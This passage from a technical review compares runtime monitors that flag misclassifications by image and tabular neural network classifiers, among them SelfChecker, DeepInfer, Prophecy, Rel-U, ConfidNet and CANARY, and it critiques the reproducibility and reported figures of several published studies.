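Pinconschi and colleagues wrote two tools to compare the monitors. TrustBench collects the datasets and classifiers and prepares them in a standard way. TrustDNN builds each monitor from labelled data, runs it on the test inputs, and records its verdicts, running time and memory use.

The rerun used 29 small classifiers from DeepInfer's code package. Each takes a row of numbers from a table and assigns it to one of two classes.

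| Dataset | Classifiers | Input features | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 12 | 28 | 1,058 |
| German credit | 9 | 22 | 100 |
| House prices | 4 | 10 | 146 |
| Pima diabetes | 4 | 8 | 77 |

The only image classifier was the CIFAR-10 network from SelfChecker's package. It has 2.9 million parameters and misclassified 1,955 of the 10,000 test images.

Pinconschi and colleagues used pre-trained classifiers and were unsure what data those had been trained on. Some of the test inputs may therefore have been in the training data.

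Only Prophecy ran on both kinds of data without changes. SelfChecker failed on the tabular classifiers because its density estimate required inverting a matrix that had no inverse. Pinconschi and colleagues fixed this by adding a small correction to the matrix. They could not get SelfChecker's code to output a verdict for each input, so they relied on its totals.

DeepInfer could not process images, softmax outputs or activation functions in separate layers. For CIFAR-10, the researchers started the conditions at an inner layer instead of the input and skipped the layers DeepInfer could not handle. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore for a modified version of DeepInfer.

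DeepInfer's code also needed repairs for the tabular data. *Artifact for the Paper "Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models"* (2024), a page from ICSE, the software engineering conference that published the method, lists the package as submitted for a "reusable" badge. Pinconschi and colleagues found separate scripts for different classifiers. These scripts left out one branch of the algorithm, and some read precomputed values from files.

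### Which original results could be reproduced

SelfChecker's CIFAR-10 result was similar in the rerun. Xiao and colleagues had reported a detection rate of 61.9% and a false-alarm rate of 2.0%, and the rerun gave 64.0% and 3.0%. The F1 score was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% originally. The package contained only this network, so the rerun did not test the other results in the original average.

DeepInfer's verdict counts in the rerun matched those in the original paper for all eight diabetes and house-price classifiers, six of the 12 bank classifiers and none of the nine credit classifiers. One credit classifier made two errors on 200 inputs. DeepInfer flagged five of those inputs in the original paper but 137 in the rerun, so at least 135 of the rerun's flags were false alarms.

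Even the number of correct predictions differed for the bank data. Ahmed and colleagues report 81% accuracy for the first bank classifier, but their table shows only 1,072 correct predictions on 2,116 inputs, or 51%. The rerun found 1,713, or 81%.

Pinconschi and colleagues gave up on reproducing the table that the recall of 0.98 comes from, because its definitions were unclear, two of the classifier files were swapped and some scripts were missing. The table also conflicts with another in the same paper. For the fourth diabetes classifier, one table lists 116 "incorrect" verdicts on 153 inputs, while the counts in the other are possible only if DeepInfer gave all 153 inputs the same verdict.

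### Swapped detections and false alarms

Pinconschi and colleagues rank the monitors by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It uses the numbers of detected failures (TP), false alarms (FP), accepted correct predictions (TN) and missed failures (FN):

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

The result is 1 for a perfect monitor, about 0 for random verdicts and −1 for a monitor that is always wrong. On the tabular data, the published averages are 0.41 for DeepInfer, 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.31 for Prophecy.

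The counts behind these averages are inconsistent. The first bank classifier was right on 856 test inputs and wrong on 202, but for DeepInfer the table lists 597 detected failures and 51 missed ones, a total of 648. It also lists 151 false alarms. Since 151 + 51 = 202, the 151 must be the detected failures and the 597 must be the false alarms. Swapping these two columns gives the right number of failures for all 30 classifiers, for both DeepInfer and Prophecy.

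Pinconschi and colleagues chose MCC partly because it stays the same when "positive" and "negative" are swapped. That is true if the swap applies to all four counts. Here, only two were swapped, which can turn a poor score into a good one. On the first bank classifier, DeepInfer's published MCC is 0.59, but its corrected detection rate is 75% and its false-alarm rate is 70%.

Other researchers can look for the source of the error in the code of the public replication package, *trustdnn/issta2024* (trustdnn, 2024). All the DeepInfer and Prophecy results below use the corrected columns.

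### Results on images

SelfChecker's CIFAR-10 counts add up without correction. The table's last row is for a version of Prophecy that Pinconschi and colleagues built from equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Published MCC | Corrected MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 63.6% | 2.6% | 85.7% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepInfer, modified | 76.3% | 48.9% | 27.5% | 0.63 | 0.22 |
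| Prophecy | 9.5% | 1.1% | 67.1% | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Prophecy, balanced data | 72.8% | 18.8% | 48.5% | 0.50 | 0.47 |

DeepInfer flagged nearly half of the correct predictions on images, although Pinconschi and colleagues concluded that it did as well as SelfChecker there. Flagging images at random would give a precision equal to the classifier's error rate, 19.6%, and DeepInfer's precision was only a little higher, at 27.5%.

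Prophecy's low detection rate came mainly from the shortage of errors in its training data. Balancing the data raised the rate from 9.5% to 72.8% without changing the type of rule. SelfChecker did not have this problem because it learned from errors on separate validation images. If the network was as accurate on these 10,000 images as on the test images, it misclassified nearly 2,000 of them.

The MCC may also overstate SelfChecker's advantage over the balanced version of Prophecy, because Prophecy flags far more images. If an operator flagged extra images at random until SelfChecker's false-alarm rate also reached 18.8%, its detection rate would rise to about 70%, slightly below Prophecy's 72.8%. SelfChecker is clearly better when false alarms must be rare, but these figures don't show which monitor is better when the operator can tolerate many.

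The number of layers may matter less than SelfChecker's design implies. According to the published settings, the comparison limited SelfChecker to the network's dense layers and their activation functions, while the earlier rerun used all activation layers. The detection rates were almost the same, at 63.6% and 64.0%. If the settings worked as described, the convolutional layers added little for this network. Access to more layers would also not explain why SelfChecker had higher precision than Prophecy, because both used only the layers of the classification head.

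### Results on tabular data

Another problem with the tabular comparison is that 13 of the 29 classifiers probably give every input the same answer. All nine credit classifiers were right on exactly 67 of 100 inputs, despite their different sizes. For two bank classifiers, one house-price classifier and one diabetes classifier, the numbers of correct and wrong predictions appear to equal the sizes of the two classes, as they would if each classifier always gave the same answer.

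If a classifier always answers "no", its errors are the inputs whose true answer is "yes". A monitor that finds these errors has learned the original task, which the classifier failed to learn. That is much easier than finding the errors of a classifier that already uses most of the available information. The table therefore gives separate averages for the two groups.

| Monitor | Detection rate, other 16 | False-alarm rate, other 16 | Detection rate, constant 13 | False-alarm rate, constant 13 |
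|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfer | 46% | 47% | 35% | 46% |
| Prophecy | 28% | 12% | 53% | 29% |
| SelfChecker | not usable | not usable | 51% | 28% |

DeepInfer flagged correct predictions about as often as wrong ones, or more often. Across all 29 classifiers, its average MCC is about −0.05, while Prophecy's is 0.21. DeepInfer probably does poorly because it never learns which predictions were wrong and its starting condition favours "yes" answers. Prophecy does better than chance, but on the 16 classifiers that distinguish between the classes, it misses almost three quarters of the errors.

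SelfChecker's figures for those 16 classifiers are unusable because they are based on the wrong number of errors. For ten bank classifiers that made about 200 errors each, the table lists 538. That is the number of errors made by the two constant bank classifiers, so the code may have treated every classifier as constant. This would happen if it chose the class with the highest output for a network with only one output. Ahmed and colleagues had already found that SelfChecker does not handle such networks properly.

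For the 13 constant classifiers, SelfChecker's counts do match the errors, and its results are almost the same as Prophecy's. Its advantage on images therefore did not extend to these small networks. Xiao and colleagues had warned that their method would be weaker on networks with few layers, and most of the tabular classifiers have only two to four.

### Running time and memory

On the tabular data, every monitor took only a few seconds to build and to run. The differences were much larger for CIFAR-10:

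| Monitor | Time to build | Time to check the test images | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 1,931 s | 1,353 s | 40 GiB |
| DeepInfer, modified | 56 s | 29 s | 28 GiB |
| Prophecy | 118 s | 26 s | 4 GiB |

SelfChecker took an average of about 135 milliseconds per image over 10,000 test images, while the other two monitors took about 3. Xiao and colleagues had measured 26 milliseconds for SelfChecker on the same type of network, using a machine with a graphics card. Pinconschi and colleagues don't list a graphics card for their server, which may explain the difference.

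DeepInfer was faster than SelfChecker in the rerun, as Ahmed and colleagues claimed, but the speedup varied with the data. They reported a factor of 3.27. In the rerun, it was between 1.2 and 1.7 for checking tabular data and about 47 for CIFAR-10. The overhead they reported as "0.22 sec" is a mislabelled ratio. On average, checking a test set took 22% as long as training the classifier. The times in their paper averaged between 0.66 and 3.46 seconds, depending on the dataset.

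## Scores learned from correct and wrong predictions

A developer can also use correct and wrong predictions to fit a suspicion score. An algorithm adjusts the weights of a formula or a small network so that wrong predictions tend to score higher than correct ones. The monitor then uses the fitted weights to score each new input. The results depend heavily on the number of weights and the number of wrong predictions available to fit them.

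### Rel-U: a weight for every pair of classes

Rel-U, short for relative uncertainty, uses only the classifier's output probabilities. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, built it on an older measure of how widely probabilities are spread. If pᵢ is the probability of class i, the Gini measure is

g(x) = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ² = Σ pᵢpⱼ over all i ≠ j

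Doctor, a monitor that Granese and colleagues published in 2021, computes a suspicion score from the classifier's output probabilities. The score is the chance that two classes drawn independently from these probabilities are different, so it is 0 if one class has all the probability.

The Gini measure ignores which classes are involved. An output of 90% cat and 10% dog gets the same value as 90% cat and 10% truck, and the same is true of Shannon entropy, another common measure of spread. But if a classifier often confuses cats with dogs and hardly ever confuses cats with trucks, the first output deserves more suspicion. Rel-U therefore gives each pair of classes a weight dᵢⱼ:

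s(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢpⱼ

For C classes, the weights form a C × C matrix D. If dᵢⱼ is 1 for every pair of different classes and 0 otherwise, the score equals the Gini measure.

### The objective and its solution

To choose the weights, the developer runs labelled held-out images through the classifier and separates the correct predictions from the wrong ones. Let E₊ be the average over the correct predictions and E₋ the average over the wrong ones. Rel-U minimises

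L(D) = (1 − λ) · E₊[s(x)] − λ · E₋[s(x)]

The first term favours low scores for correct predictions and the second favours high scores for errors. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them.

The weights must satisfy four conditions. The diagonal weights dᵢᵢ are 0, no weight is negative, dᵢⱼ equals dⱼᵢ, and the squares of the weights add up to at most a constant K. Without the last condition, one could keep lowering L(D) just by scaling up all the weights.

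Since L(D) is a weighted sum of the dᵢⱼ, the best weights follow directly from two sets of averages, with no training loop. For i ≠ j,

dᵢⱼ = (1/Z) · max(0, λ · E₋[pᵢpⱼ] − (1 − λ) · E₊[pᵢpⱼ])

The constant Z scales the weights to the limit K and does not affect how the inputs are ranked. A pair of classes gets a large weight if the two share the probability much more in wrong predictions than in correct ones. If every weight is 0, Dadalto and colleagues use the Gini measure instead.

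### A confident output with a high score

Suppose a classifier has three classes (cat, dog and truck) and λ is 0.5. The table gives invented averages of the products pᵢpⱼ and the resulting weights, multiplied by 100 for readability.

| Pair | Average in wrong predictions | Average in correct predictions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.15 | 0.03 | 6 |
| Cat and truck | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1 |
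| Dog and truck | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |

The weight for cat and dog is 100 × (0.5 × 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.03) = 6. For dog and truck the difference is negative, so the weight is 0. Three new images then get these scores:

| Cat | Dog | Truck | Entropy | Gini | Rel-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.47 bits | 0.18 | 1.08 |
| 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.88 bits | 0.42 | 0.42 |

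Each pair appears twice in the sum, so the first score is 2 × 6 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.08. The first image is the most suspicious of the three according to Rel-U, although its entropy is low and the classifier is 90% confident. The third image would be the most suspicious according to softmax confidence, entropy or the Gini measure.

Rel-U can't detect a mistake if the classifier is almost certain of its prediction. An output of 99.9% cat and 0.1% dog scores only 0.012, because the product of the two probabilities is tiny. Rel-U also gives 90% cat and 10% dog the same score as 10% cat and 90% dog, so it can't use the fact that a classifier often mistakes dogs for cats but seldom cats for dogs. A monitor with a separate profile for each predicted class could.

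### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

Dadalto and colleagues split the test images into one part for fitting D and choosing the settings, and a separate part for measuring performance. They repeated this with ten random seeds.

Their main measure is the share of errors a monitor misses when it accepts 95% of correct predictions. The table gives the equivalent detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, for networks with standard training. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. ODIN is softmax confidence with two adjustments, described below. The last column shows results for a small network that takes the classifier's internal values as input and learns from the same tuning images as Rel-U.

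| Classifier and images | Softmax confidence | ODIN | Doctor | Rel-U | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 67.3% | 75.5% | 78.5% | 81.7% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 74.2% | 80.6% | 85.7% | 85.9% | 66.4% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 54.9% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.5% | 21.6% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 61.7% | 65.1% | 67.3% | 36.7% |

The 20 comparisons of softmax confidence, ODIN, Doctor and Rel-U included networks trained with four other methods. Rel-U was best in 11 and tied with Doctor for first place in three. It did badly on networks trained with logit normalisation, a method meant to reduce overconfidence. ODIN was best in all four of those comparisons.

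The lead over softmax confidence comes largely from tuning. ODIN, Doctor and Rel-U all divide the class scores by a temperature T before the softmax and shift the image's pixels slightly, by an amount ε. Dadalto and colleagues chose T and ε separately for each method and network, and for Rel-U they also chose λ. With the default settings (T = 1, ε = 0 and λ = 0.5), Rel-U detected 67.3% of the errors of DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, the same as softmax confidence. With these settings, it also did 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points worse than Doctor on all four CIFAR classifiers, so the learned weights were no better than Doctor's equal ones.

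On ImageNet, the default version of Rel-U detected 48.3% of a ResNet-50's errors, while Doctor detected only 24.0%. The network's confidence matched its accuracy poorly. After the researchers corrected this by adjusting the temperature, Doctor detected 44.6% and Rel-U 47.0%. Fitting this single number therefore gave Doctor most of the advantage that Rel-U had gained from a matrix with about half a million different weights.

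The reported variation between seeds is puzzling too. For DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation is 4.7 percentage points for softmax confidence and 0.2 for Rel-U. The classifier made about 600 errors on the full test set, so one error more or less would change the rate by about 0.2 points. Results from ten random splits should vary by more than that. Perhaps "seed" referred to different things for the two methods.

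Dadalto and colleagues describe the monitors' AUROC values, which summarise performance over all thresholds, as similar to one another and comparable to the 92% and 93% that another method reached on the two CIFAR-10 networks. Rel-U has an advantage only at low false-alarm rates.

### The number of labelled errors

Dadalto and colleagues say Rel-U needs hundreds or a few thousand labelled images, compared with hundreds of thousands for methods that retrain the classifier. The number of errors among those images matters more than the number of images. In the tests on altered images described below, their smallest tuning set had 1,000 images, and a ResNet-34 that is 95.4% accurate would misclassify about 46 of them. Rel-U has one weight for each pair of classes, so ten classes give 45 weights and there was roughly one error for each.

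With 100 classes, Rel-U has 4,950 weights, one for each pair of classes, but even half of the CIFAR-100 test images would contain only about 1,050 errors of the ResNet-34. Rel-U generally improved with more tuning data, especially on CIFAR-100. It can work with fewer errors than weights because each error contributes to all the pairs among which the classifier divided its probability. It also pools the errors of all classes in one matrix, whereas Hu and colleagues had to divide their few errors among ten profiles.

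### Tuning on clean images and testing on altered ones

A deployed monitor will receive images that differ from its tuning data. Dadalto and colleagues tuned Rel-U on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on copies with 19 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and noise, at the highest of five intensities. The damage lowered the ResNet-34's accuracy by an average of 35 percentage points. The table shows results for a tuning set of 1,000 clean images. Detection rates are again given at 5% false alarms, and the last row is calculated from the results for all 19 kinds of damage.

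| Damage | AUROC, Doctor | AUROC, Rel-U | Detection, Doctor | Detection, Rel-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 91% | 91% | 70% | 67% |
| Defocus blur | 75% | 82% | 40% | 51% |
| Fog | 73% | 81% | 22% | 44% |
| Gaussian noise | 60% | 60% | 15% | 13% |
| Average of all 19 | 75% | 78% | 35% | 40% |

Rel-U's weights, learned from clean images, still helped with fog and blur, but not with noise. On the DenseNet-121, its average AUROC was only about one point higher than Doctor's. Rel-U may be slightly better than Doctor on damaged images, but it detected only 40% of errors there, compared with 86% on clean images with tuned settings. Reaching even 40% would require the operator to reset the threshold for each kind of damage to keep false alarms at 5%.

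Another experiment tested whether Rel-U could tell CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images. Its tuning data included equal numbers of both, so the experiment did not test how the monitor handles images unlike its tuning data.

### ConfidNet: predicting the probability of the true class

The small network in the results table did worse than softmax confidence on all four classifiers. It had two hidden layers of 128 neurons and learned from labels that marked each prediction as right or wrong. Its training data probably contained too few errors for so many weights. The decision rules had a similar problem when they overfitted CLIP's errors.

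In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) train ConfidNet, also a small network, on a more detailed target, the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. If a classifier gives a picture of a ship 60% for "truck" and 35% for "ship", its softmax confidence is 60% and its true class probability is 35%.

With K classes, two facts link this probability to errors:

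- If it is above 1/2, the prediction is correct, because no other class can have a higher probability.
- If it is below 1/K, the prediction is wrong, because at least one other class must have more than 1/K.

Between these limits, the prediction can be correct or wrong. With three classes, probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% give a correct prediction if the first class is the true one. Probabilities of 55%, 45% and 0% give an error if the second class is the true one, although the true class has a higher probability (45%) than in the correct case (40%). Corbière and colleagues found very few such overlaps in practice.

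The true class is unknown at runtime, so ConfidNet has to estimate its probability. It consists of five dense layers attached to the classifier's second-to-last layer, and outputs a number c(x) between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average squared difference from the target over N labelled images:

loss = (1/N) · Σ (c(xₙ) − true class probability of xₙ)²

The developer first trains these layers while leaving the encoder unchanged. In a second stage, the developer gives ConfidNet its own copy of the encoder and trains that copy further, without changing the classifier.

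The detailed target helps because it distinguishes near misses from complete failures. On CIFAR-10, training with right-or-wrong labels instead of the detailed target reduced the area under the precision-recall curve for errors (AUPR) from 49.9% to 48.0%.

Corbière, Thome and colleagues repeated the tests with five runs per dataset in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020). SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. The last two columns compare training ConfidNet on the classifier's own training images with training it on a held-out tenth of the data.

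| Classifier and images | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, ConfidNet | AUPR, training images | AUPR, held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, MNIST | 97.3% | 97.9% | 59.7% | 38.2% |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 98.5% | 98.7% | 45.5% | 31.9% |
| Small convolutional network, SVHN | 92.9% | 93.2% | 48.6% | 43.2% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 92.1% | 53.7% | 53.0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 85.9% | 87.2% | 73.6% | 73.8% |

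ConfidNet beat softmax confidence on every dataset, but its gains in AUROC were at most 1.3 percentage points. The separate encoder roughly doubles the computation. Without it, ConfidNet's AUPR on CIFAR-100, the hardest of the five tasks, was 71.3%, the same as that of softmax confidence.

Using held-out data for the profiles mostly made the results worse here, although held-out data are usually the better choice. The MNIST classifiers were more than 97% accurate on both training and held-out images, so a held-out tenth of the data contained far fewer errors than the training set. The CIFAR-100 classifier was 95.6% accurate on its training images and 66.0% accurate on held-out ones, so a held-out tenth would contain about 1,700 errors and the remaining images about 2,000. For this classifier, using held-out images gave slightly better results.

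Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on the training set and evaluated it on the test set, so it did not learn from the errors used to evaluate it. Neither paper specifies in its main text which images they used to decide when to stop training.

### A monitor that analyses five layers

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, July 2026) proposes a monitor for a ResNet-50 classifier that is 94% accurate on CIFAR-10. For each image, the monitor records the classifier's activations after each of the four main stages and just before the final layer.

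At each of the five points, the monitor treats the activations as a signal and summarises them in 112 numbers. Of these, 64 describe how strongly the values fluctuate at different frequencies, 32 come from wavelets, which measure fluctuations at several scales, and 16 are statistics such as the mean and variance. A recurrent network processes the five summaries in both directions, and a small network then outputs the probability of an error. The monitor has about 1.3 million parameters, 5% as many as the ResNet-50, and takes 15 milliseconds per image.

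The proposal is based on the idea that frequencies change more from layer to layer when the classifier is wrong. Arunan J calls this change spectral drift and measured an average of 6.99 for wrong predictions and 6.86 for correct ones. The difference is statistically significant but tiny compared with the variation between images. If both groups followed a normal distribution, a difference of this size would give an AUROC of only about 55%. The monitor as a whole performed better without the frequency features (95.8%) than with them (90.9%), although Arunan J trained the two versions for different lengths of time.

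Three monitors trained with different random seeds reached AUROCs of 90.9%, 50.0% (no better than chance) and 96.2%, an average of 79.0%. A version for the smaller ResNet-18 reached 51.9%.

The two high values are unreliable because the monitor may have been evaluated on images it had learned from. Arunan J describes using the CIFAR-10 "validation set" to supply ordinary errors for training, to decide when to stop training and to produce the reported results, and it mentions no separate test set. A set of 10,000 images would contain about 600 errors, or one for every 2,000 of the monitor's parameters, so the monitor could memorise them. Even if the training images were separate, stopping when the AUROC on the evaluation images is highest would inflate the result.

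The comparison with other methods is also doubtful. Arunan J reports an AUROC of 50.5% for softmax confidence, which is close to chance, while Corbière and colleagues measured 91.2% on CIFAR-10. Corbière and colleagues used a different network, but that can hardly explain such a low result for a classifier that is 94% accurate. A mistake in the evaluation is more likely, so the claimed lead of 25 to 30 points is not credible.

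### What a learned score gains and loses

A learned score can give more weight to the neurons that best separate errors from correct predictions. Comparing an input with two average profiles also involves weights, but crude ones. If a is the correct profile and b the incorrect one, then

‖x − a‖² − ‖x − b‖² = 2(b − a) · x + constant

Each neuron's weight is proportional to the difference between its two averages, however much the neuron varies from image to image.

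In the truck example from the start, the correct profile was (5, 1), the incorrect one (2, 4) and the misclassified image (3, 3). Suppose there is a third neuron, unrelated to errors, that varies between 0 and 40. By chance, its average is 18 in the correct profile and 22 in the incorrect one, and its value for the new image is 10. The image is then 8.5 from the correct profile and 12.1 from the incorrect one, so the monitor now accepts the error. A score fitted to enough examples would give the third neuron almost no weight and flag the image based on the first two.

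Rel-U is closer to a stored profile than to a network like ConfidNet. With λ = 0.5, its weights are the differences between two averages, with negative values set to 0. It learns which pairs of classes matter, but does not account for how much each product varies. This simplicity probably explains why it did much better than the small network on the same tuning images.

Learned scores are harder to inspect than box monitors or decision rules. For ten classes, a developer can still read Rel-U's 45 weights, and Dadalto and colleagues found a high weight for cats and dogs, which their classifier often confused. ConfidNet returns only a number. A box monitor can show which neuron was out of range, and a decision rule lists its conditions, some of which a solver can use in a proof. If ConfidNet misses an error, a developer has no single limit to correct, and retraining it may change its results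 on other images. Its training also doesn't determine what it outputs for an input unlike any training image, whereas a box monitor rejects anything outside its boxes.

A learned score also needs labelled errors, while a developer can build boxes from correct predictions alone. Corbière and colleagues name the shortage of errors as a limitation and suggest creating artificial ones. Arunan J did so by rotating and shifting images, adding noise and running adversarial attacks. But artificial errors may have different causes from ordinary ones. Hu and colleagues traced most errors under one attack to the encoder, but most ordinary errors to the head. A score fitted mostly to attacked images may therefore learn patterns that are rare among the errors it has to catch in use.

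## Tests against the classifier's own confidence

A classifier's softmax confidence is already available with every prediction. A monitor that compares inputs with stored examples needs extra data, memory and upkeep, so it is worth having only if it catches failures that confidence misses. Four studies from 2026 compared confidence with distance from stored examples or another added signal. Distance alone was usually worse than confidence at detecting ordinary misclassifications. Adding it to confidence helped a little or made detection worse, depending on how the researchers combined the two. The gains were larger for inputs very unlike the training data. None of the studies tested a separate profile of incorrect behaviour.

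### Why confidence and distance catch different inputs

A misclassified image of a familiar kind often lies near the boundary between two classes, where the classifier's confidence is low. An unknown object may lie far from every stored example and still be classified with high confidence.

For example, suppose the embedding is a single number v, and the head gives "truck" the score v and "ship" the score 0. The correctly classified trucks in the training data have values of v between 0.2 and 8. Two new images arrive, and the classifier classifies both as trucks:

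| New image | v | Softmax confidence | Within the range of stored trucks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship that looks like a truck | 0.3 | 57% | Yes |
| A piano | 20 | almost 100% | No |

The confidence test detects the ship but misses the piano, which the distance test detects. The classifier is very confident about the piano because the score for "truck" keeps growing as v moves away from the boundary, even where there were no training examples.

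Real inputs don't always fit this division. An unknown object can also have an embedding between two classes and a low confidence. A misclassified image can have an embedding typical of the wrong class and a high confidence, in which case neither the embedding nor the confidence reveals the error. Shin and Kim acknowledge that their monitor, CANARY, has this limit.

### Nine feature-based methods on ObjectNet

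Shin and Kim compared CANARY with 19 other scores, including softmax confidence and nine "feature-based" methods, which use the embedding and mostly compare it with stored training data. They ran every score on five ImageNet classifiers that are 80% to 86% accurate on ordinary test images. One test used 16,825 photos from ObjectNet, a set of photos of everyday objects that other researchers took independently of ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC for softmax confidence, four of the nine feature-based methods and CANARY.

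| Score | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 82.2% | 81.0% | 79.4% | 81.8% | 80.2% |
| fDBD | 81.7% | 81.3% | 81.8% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 81.9% | 78.2% | 82.2% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| TrustScore | 77.9% | 76.7% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 77.1% |
| Deep kNN | 50.0% | 34.9% | 67.4% | 57.6% | 70.9% |
| CANARY | 82.2% | 81.2% | 80.9% | 82.6% | 82.0% |

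The nine feature-based methods beat confidence in 12 of 45 comparisons across the five classifiers. Six of those wins were on Swin-B, where confidence was weakest, and none were on ViT-B/16, where it was strongest. By excess AURC, the feature-based methods won 18 of the 45.

fDBD won four comparisons, more than any other method. It is also the least like a stored profile, because it mainly measures how far an embedding lies from the boundaries between classes. The other eight methods won only 8 of their 40 comparisons.

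A method can beat confidence on one classifier and do worse on another, so a developer who wanted to gain a few points would need to know in advance which method suited the classifier. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which compares an embedding's distance from a class with its distance from the training data as a whole, gained 2.8 points over confidence on Swin-B but lost 2.8 on ResNet-50. Deep kNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training images of any class, did worse than chance on ResNet-50, where misclassified images tended to be closer to the training data than correctly classified ones.

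ObjectNet was a fairly favourable test for these methods. Shin and Kim also ran 385 tests on damaged ImageNet images, photos that are unusually hard for classifiers, and artistic renditions such as drawings. In AUROC, fDBD matched or beat confidence in 40 of these tests, TrustScore in 17 and relative Mahalanobis distance in 15. In its worst test, relative Mahalanobis distance scored 44 points below confidence.

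Results were more mixed for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. Averaged over all kinds of image damage, five of the nine methods beat confidence on a WideResNet, but only fDBD did on a ResNet-18. Both classifiers were tested on the same images, so the difference came from the models.

### How CANARY adds distance to confidence

CANARY stores only a correct profile, made up of individual embeddings instead of an average:

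1. The developer collects the embeddings of all correctly classified training images and finds the 512 directions in which they vary most. CANARY removes these directions and keeps the rest, which for ViT-B/16 leaves 256 of 768 numbers.
2. For a new image, CANARY measures the distance to the 100th-nearest stored example of the predicted class.
3. It converts this distance into a typicality t, the share of correctly classified validation images that lie further from their own class's examples. It also converts softmax confidence into a rank c, the share of those images with a lower confidence.
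4. It combines the two in one score, where a higher value means a more trustworthy prediction:

S = w · ln c + (1 − w) · ln t

The developer chooses the weight w that maximises AUROC on ordinary validation images. For the five classifiers, w was between 0.70 and 0.95.

At w = 0.95, distance has little influence. A fall in an image's typicality from 50% to 1% lowers its score as much as a fall in its confidence rank from 50% to 41%. At w = 0.70, the same fall in typicality lowers the score as much as a fall in confidence rank from 50% to 9%.

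CANARY's AUROC matched or beat that of the classifier's own confidence in 379 of the 385 tests, and its worst loss was 0.02 points. Losses were few and small partly because CANARY gives confidence a large weight, which also limits its gains. Averaged over each classifier's 77 tests, AUROC rose by 0.1 points for ViT-B/16 and by 0.9 points for EfficientNet-B4. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for EfficientNet-B4 on artistic renditions.

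Shin and Kim found that CANARY helps most with classifiers whose own confidence is worst at distinguishing correct predictions from errors. A developer can therefore use the AUROC of confidence on ordinary validation images to roughly predict the benefit before deployment. Shin and Kim call this the "headroom law", but it is a trend across nine ImageNet classifiers, and they have no derivation for it.

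They also investigated why distance adds so little. On ViT-B/16, comparing an image with examples of its predicted class instead of all classes raised AUROC by 5.6 points when they used distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined distance with confidence. Class-specific distance mostly captures how clearly an image belongs to its class, which confidence already measures.

This is also their reason for removing the 512 main directions, which mostly separate the classes. Removing directions hardly affects accuracy. On the five main classifiers, CANARY's AUROC varied by at most 0.2 points as the share removed ranged from none to 90%. The main benefit of removing them is a smaller store, which takes about 0.6 GB for ViT-B/16. Checking one image takes about 50 microseconds on a graphics card.

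### A combination that did worse than confidence

In ShiftGuard, Gogulapati used a logistic regression to combine softmax confidence and entropy with the distance to the class average described earlier. This combination performed worse than confidence alone. Gogulapati fitted the regression on 1,000 held-out images, 76 of which the classifier had misclassified.

On 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the AUROC was 92.3% for confidence, 82.2% for distance and 88.1% for the combination. Confidence and entropy without distance reached 92.4%, so distance lowered the combination's AUROC. The table shows how many of the classifier's 708 errors were among its most trusted predictions.

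| Predictions accepted | Errors, confidence | Errors, distance | Errors, combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 48 | 34 |
| 7,000 | 43 | 157 | 111 |
| 8,000 | 98 | 269 | 171 |
| 9,000 | 283 | 461 | 286 |

The combination did the most harm among the most trusted predictions. Gogulapati suggests, without testing it, that most predictions have a confidence so close to 100% that the regression barely distinguishes between them, so random variation in distance can reorder them.

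The published weights support this explanation. If two images have confidences of 99.99% and 99%, and a single other class has the remaining probability in each case, the regression ranks the second as more suspicious. The order reverses if the first lies 0.10 further from its class average, which is less than one standard deviation of the distances (0.14). So ordinary variation in distance can outweigh a hundredfold difference in the remaining probability.

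CANARY may avoid this problem by converting confidence into a rank, which spreads out the values crowded near 100%. Its weight is also chosen to give the best ranking, whereas logistic regression is fitted to estimate error probabilities. But the two studies used different distances and classifiers, so the cause is unclear from them.

Errors among the most trusted predictions make it harder to guarantee a low error rate. Gogulapati looked for thresholds that would, with 95% confidence, keep the error rate among accepted predictions below 5%. When chosen with 1,000 labelled images, the thresholds accepted 85% of the test images using the classifier's confidence, 81% using the combination and 62% using distance. With 250 labelled images, the threshold on the classifier's confidence accepted 71%, but no threshold on either of the other two scores qualified. The guarantee had to hold for 315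 candidate rules at once, so even a threshold with no errors had to accept at least 171 labelled images to qualify.

These results come from one classifier and one training run. Gogulapati tested ShiftGuard only on clean images, so there are no results for shifted data.

### Two thresholds for errors and unfamiliar inputs

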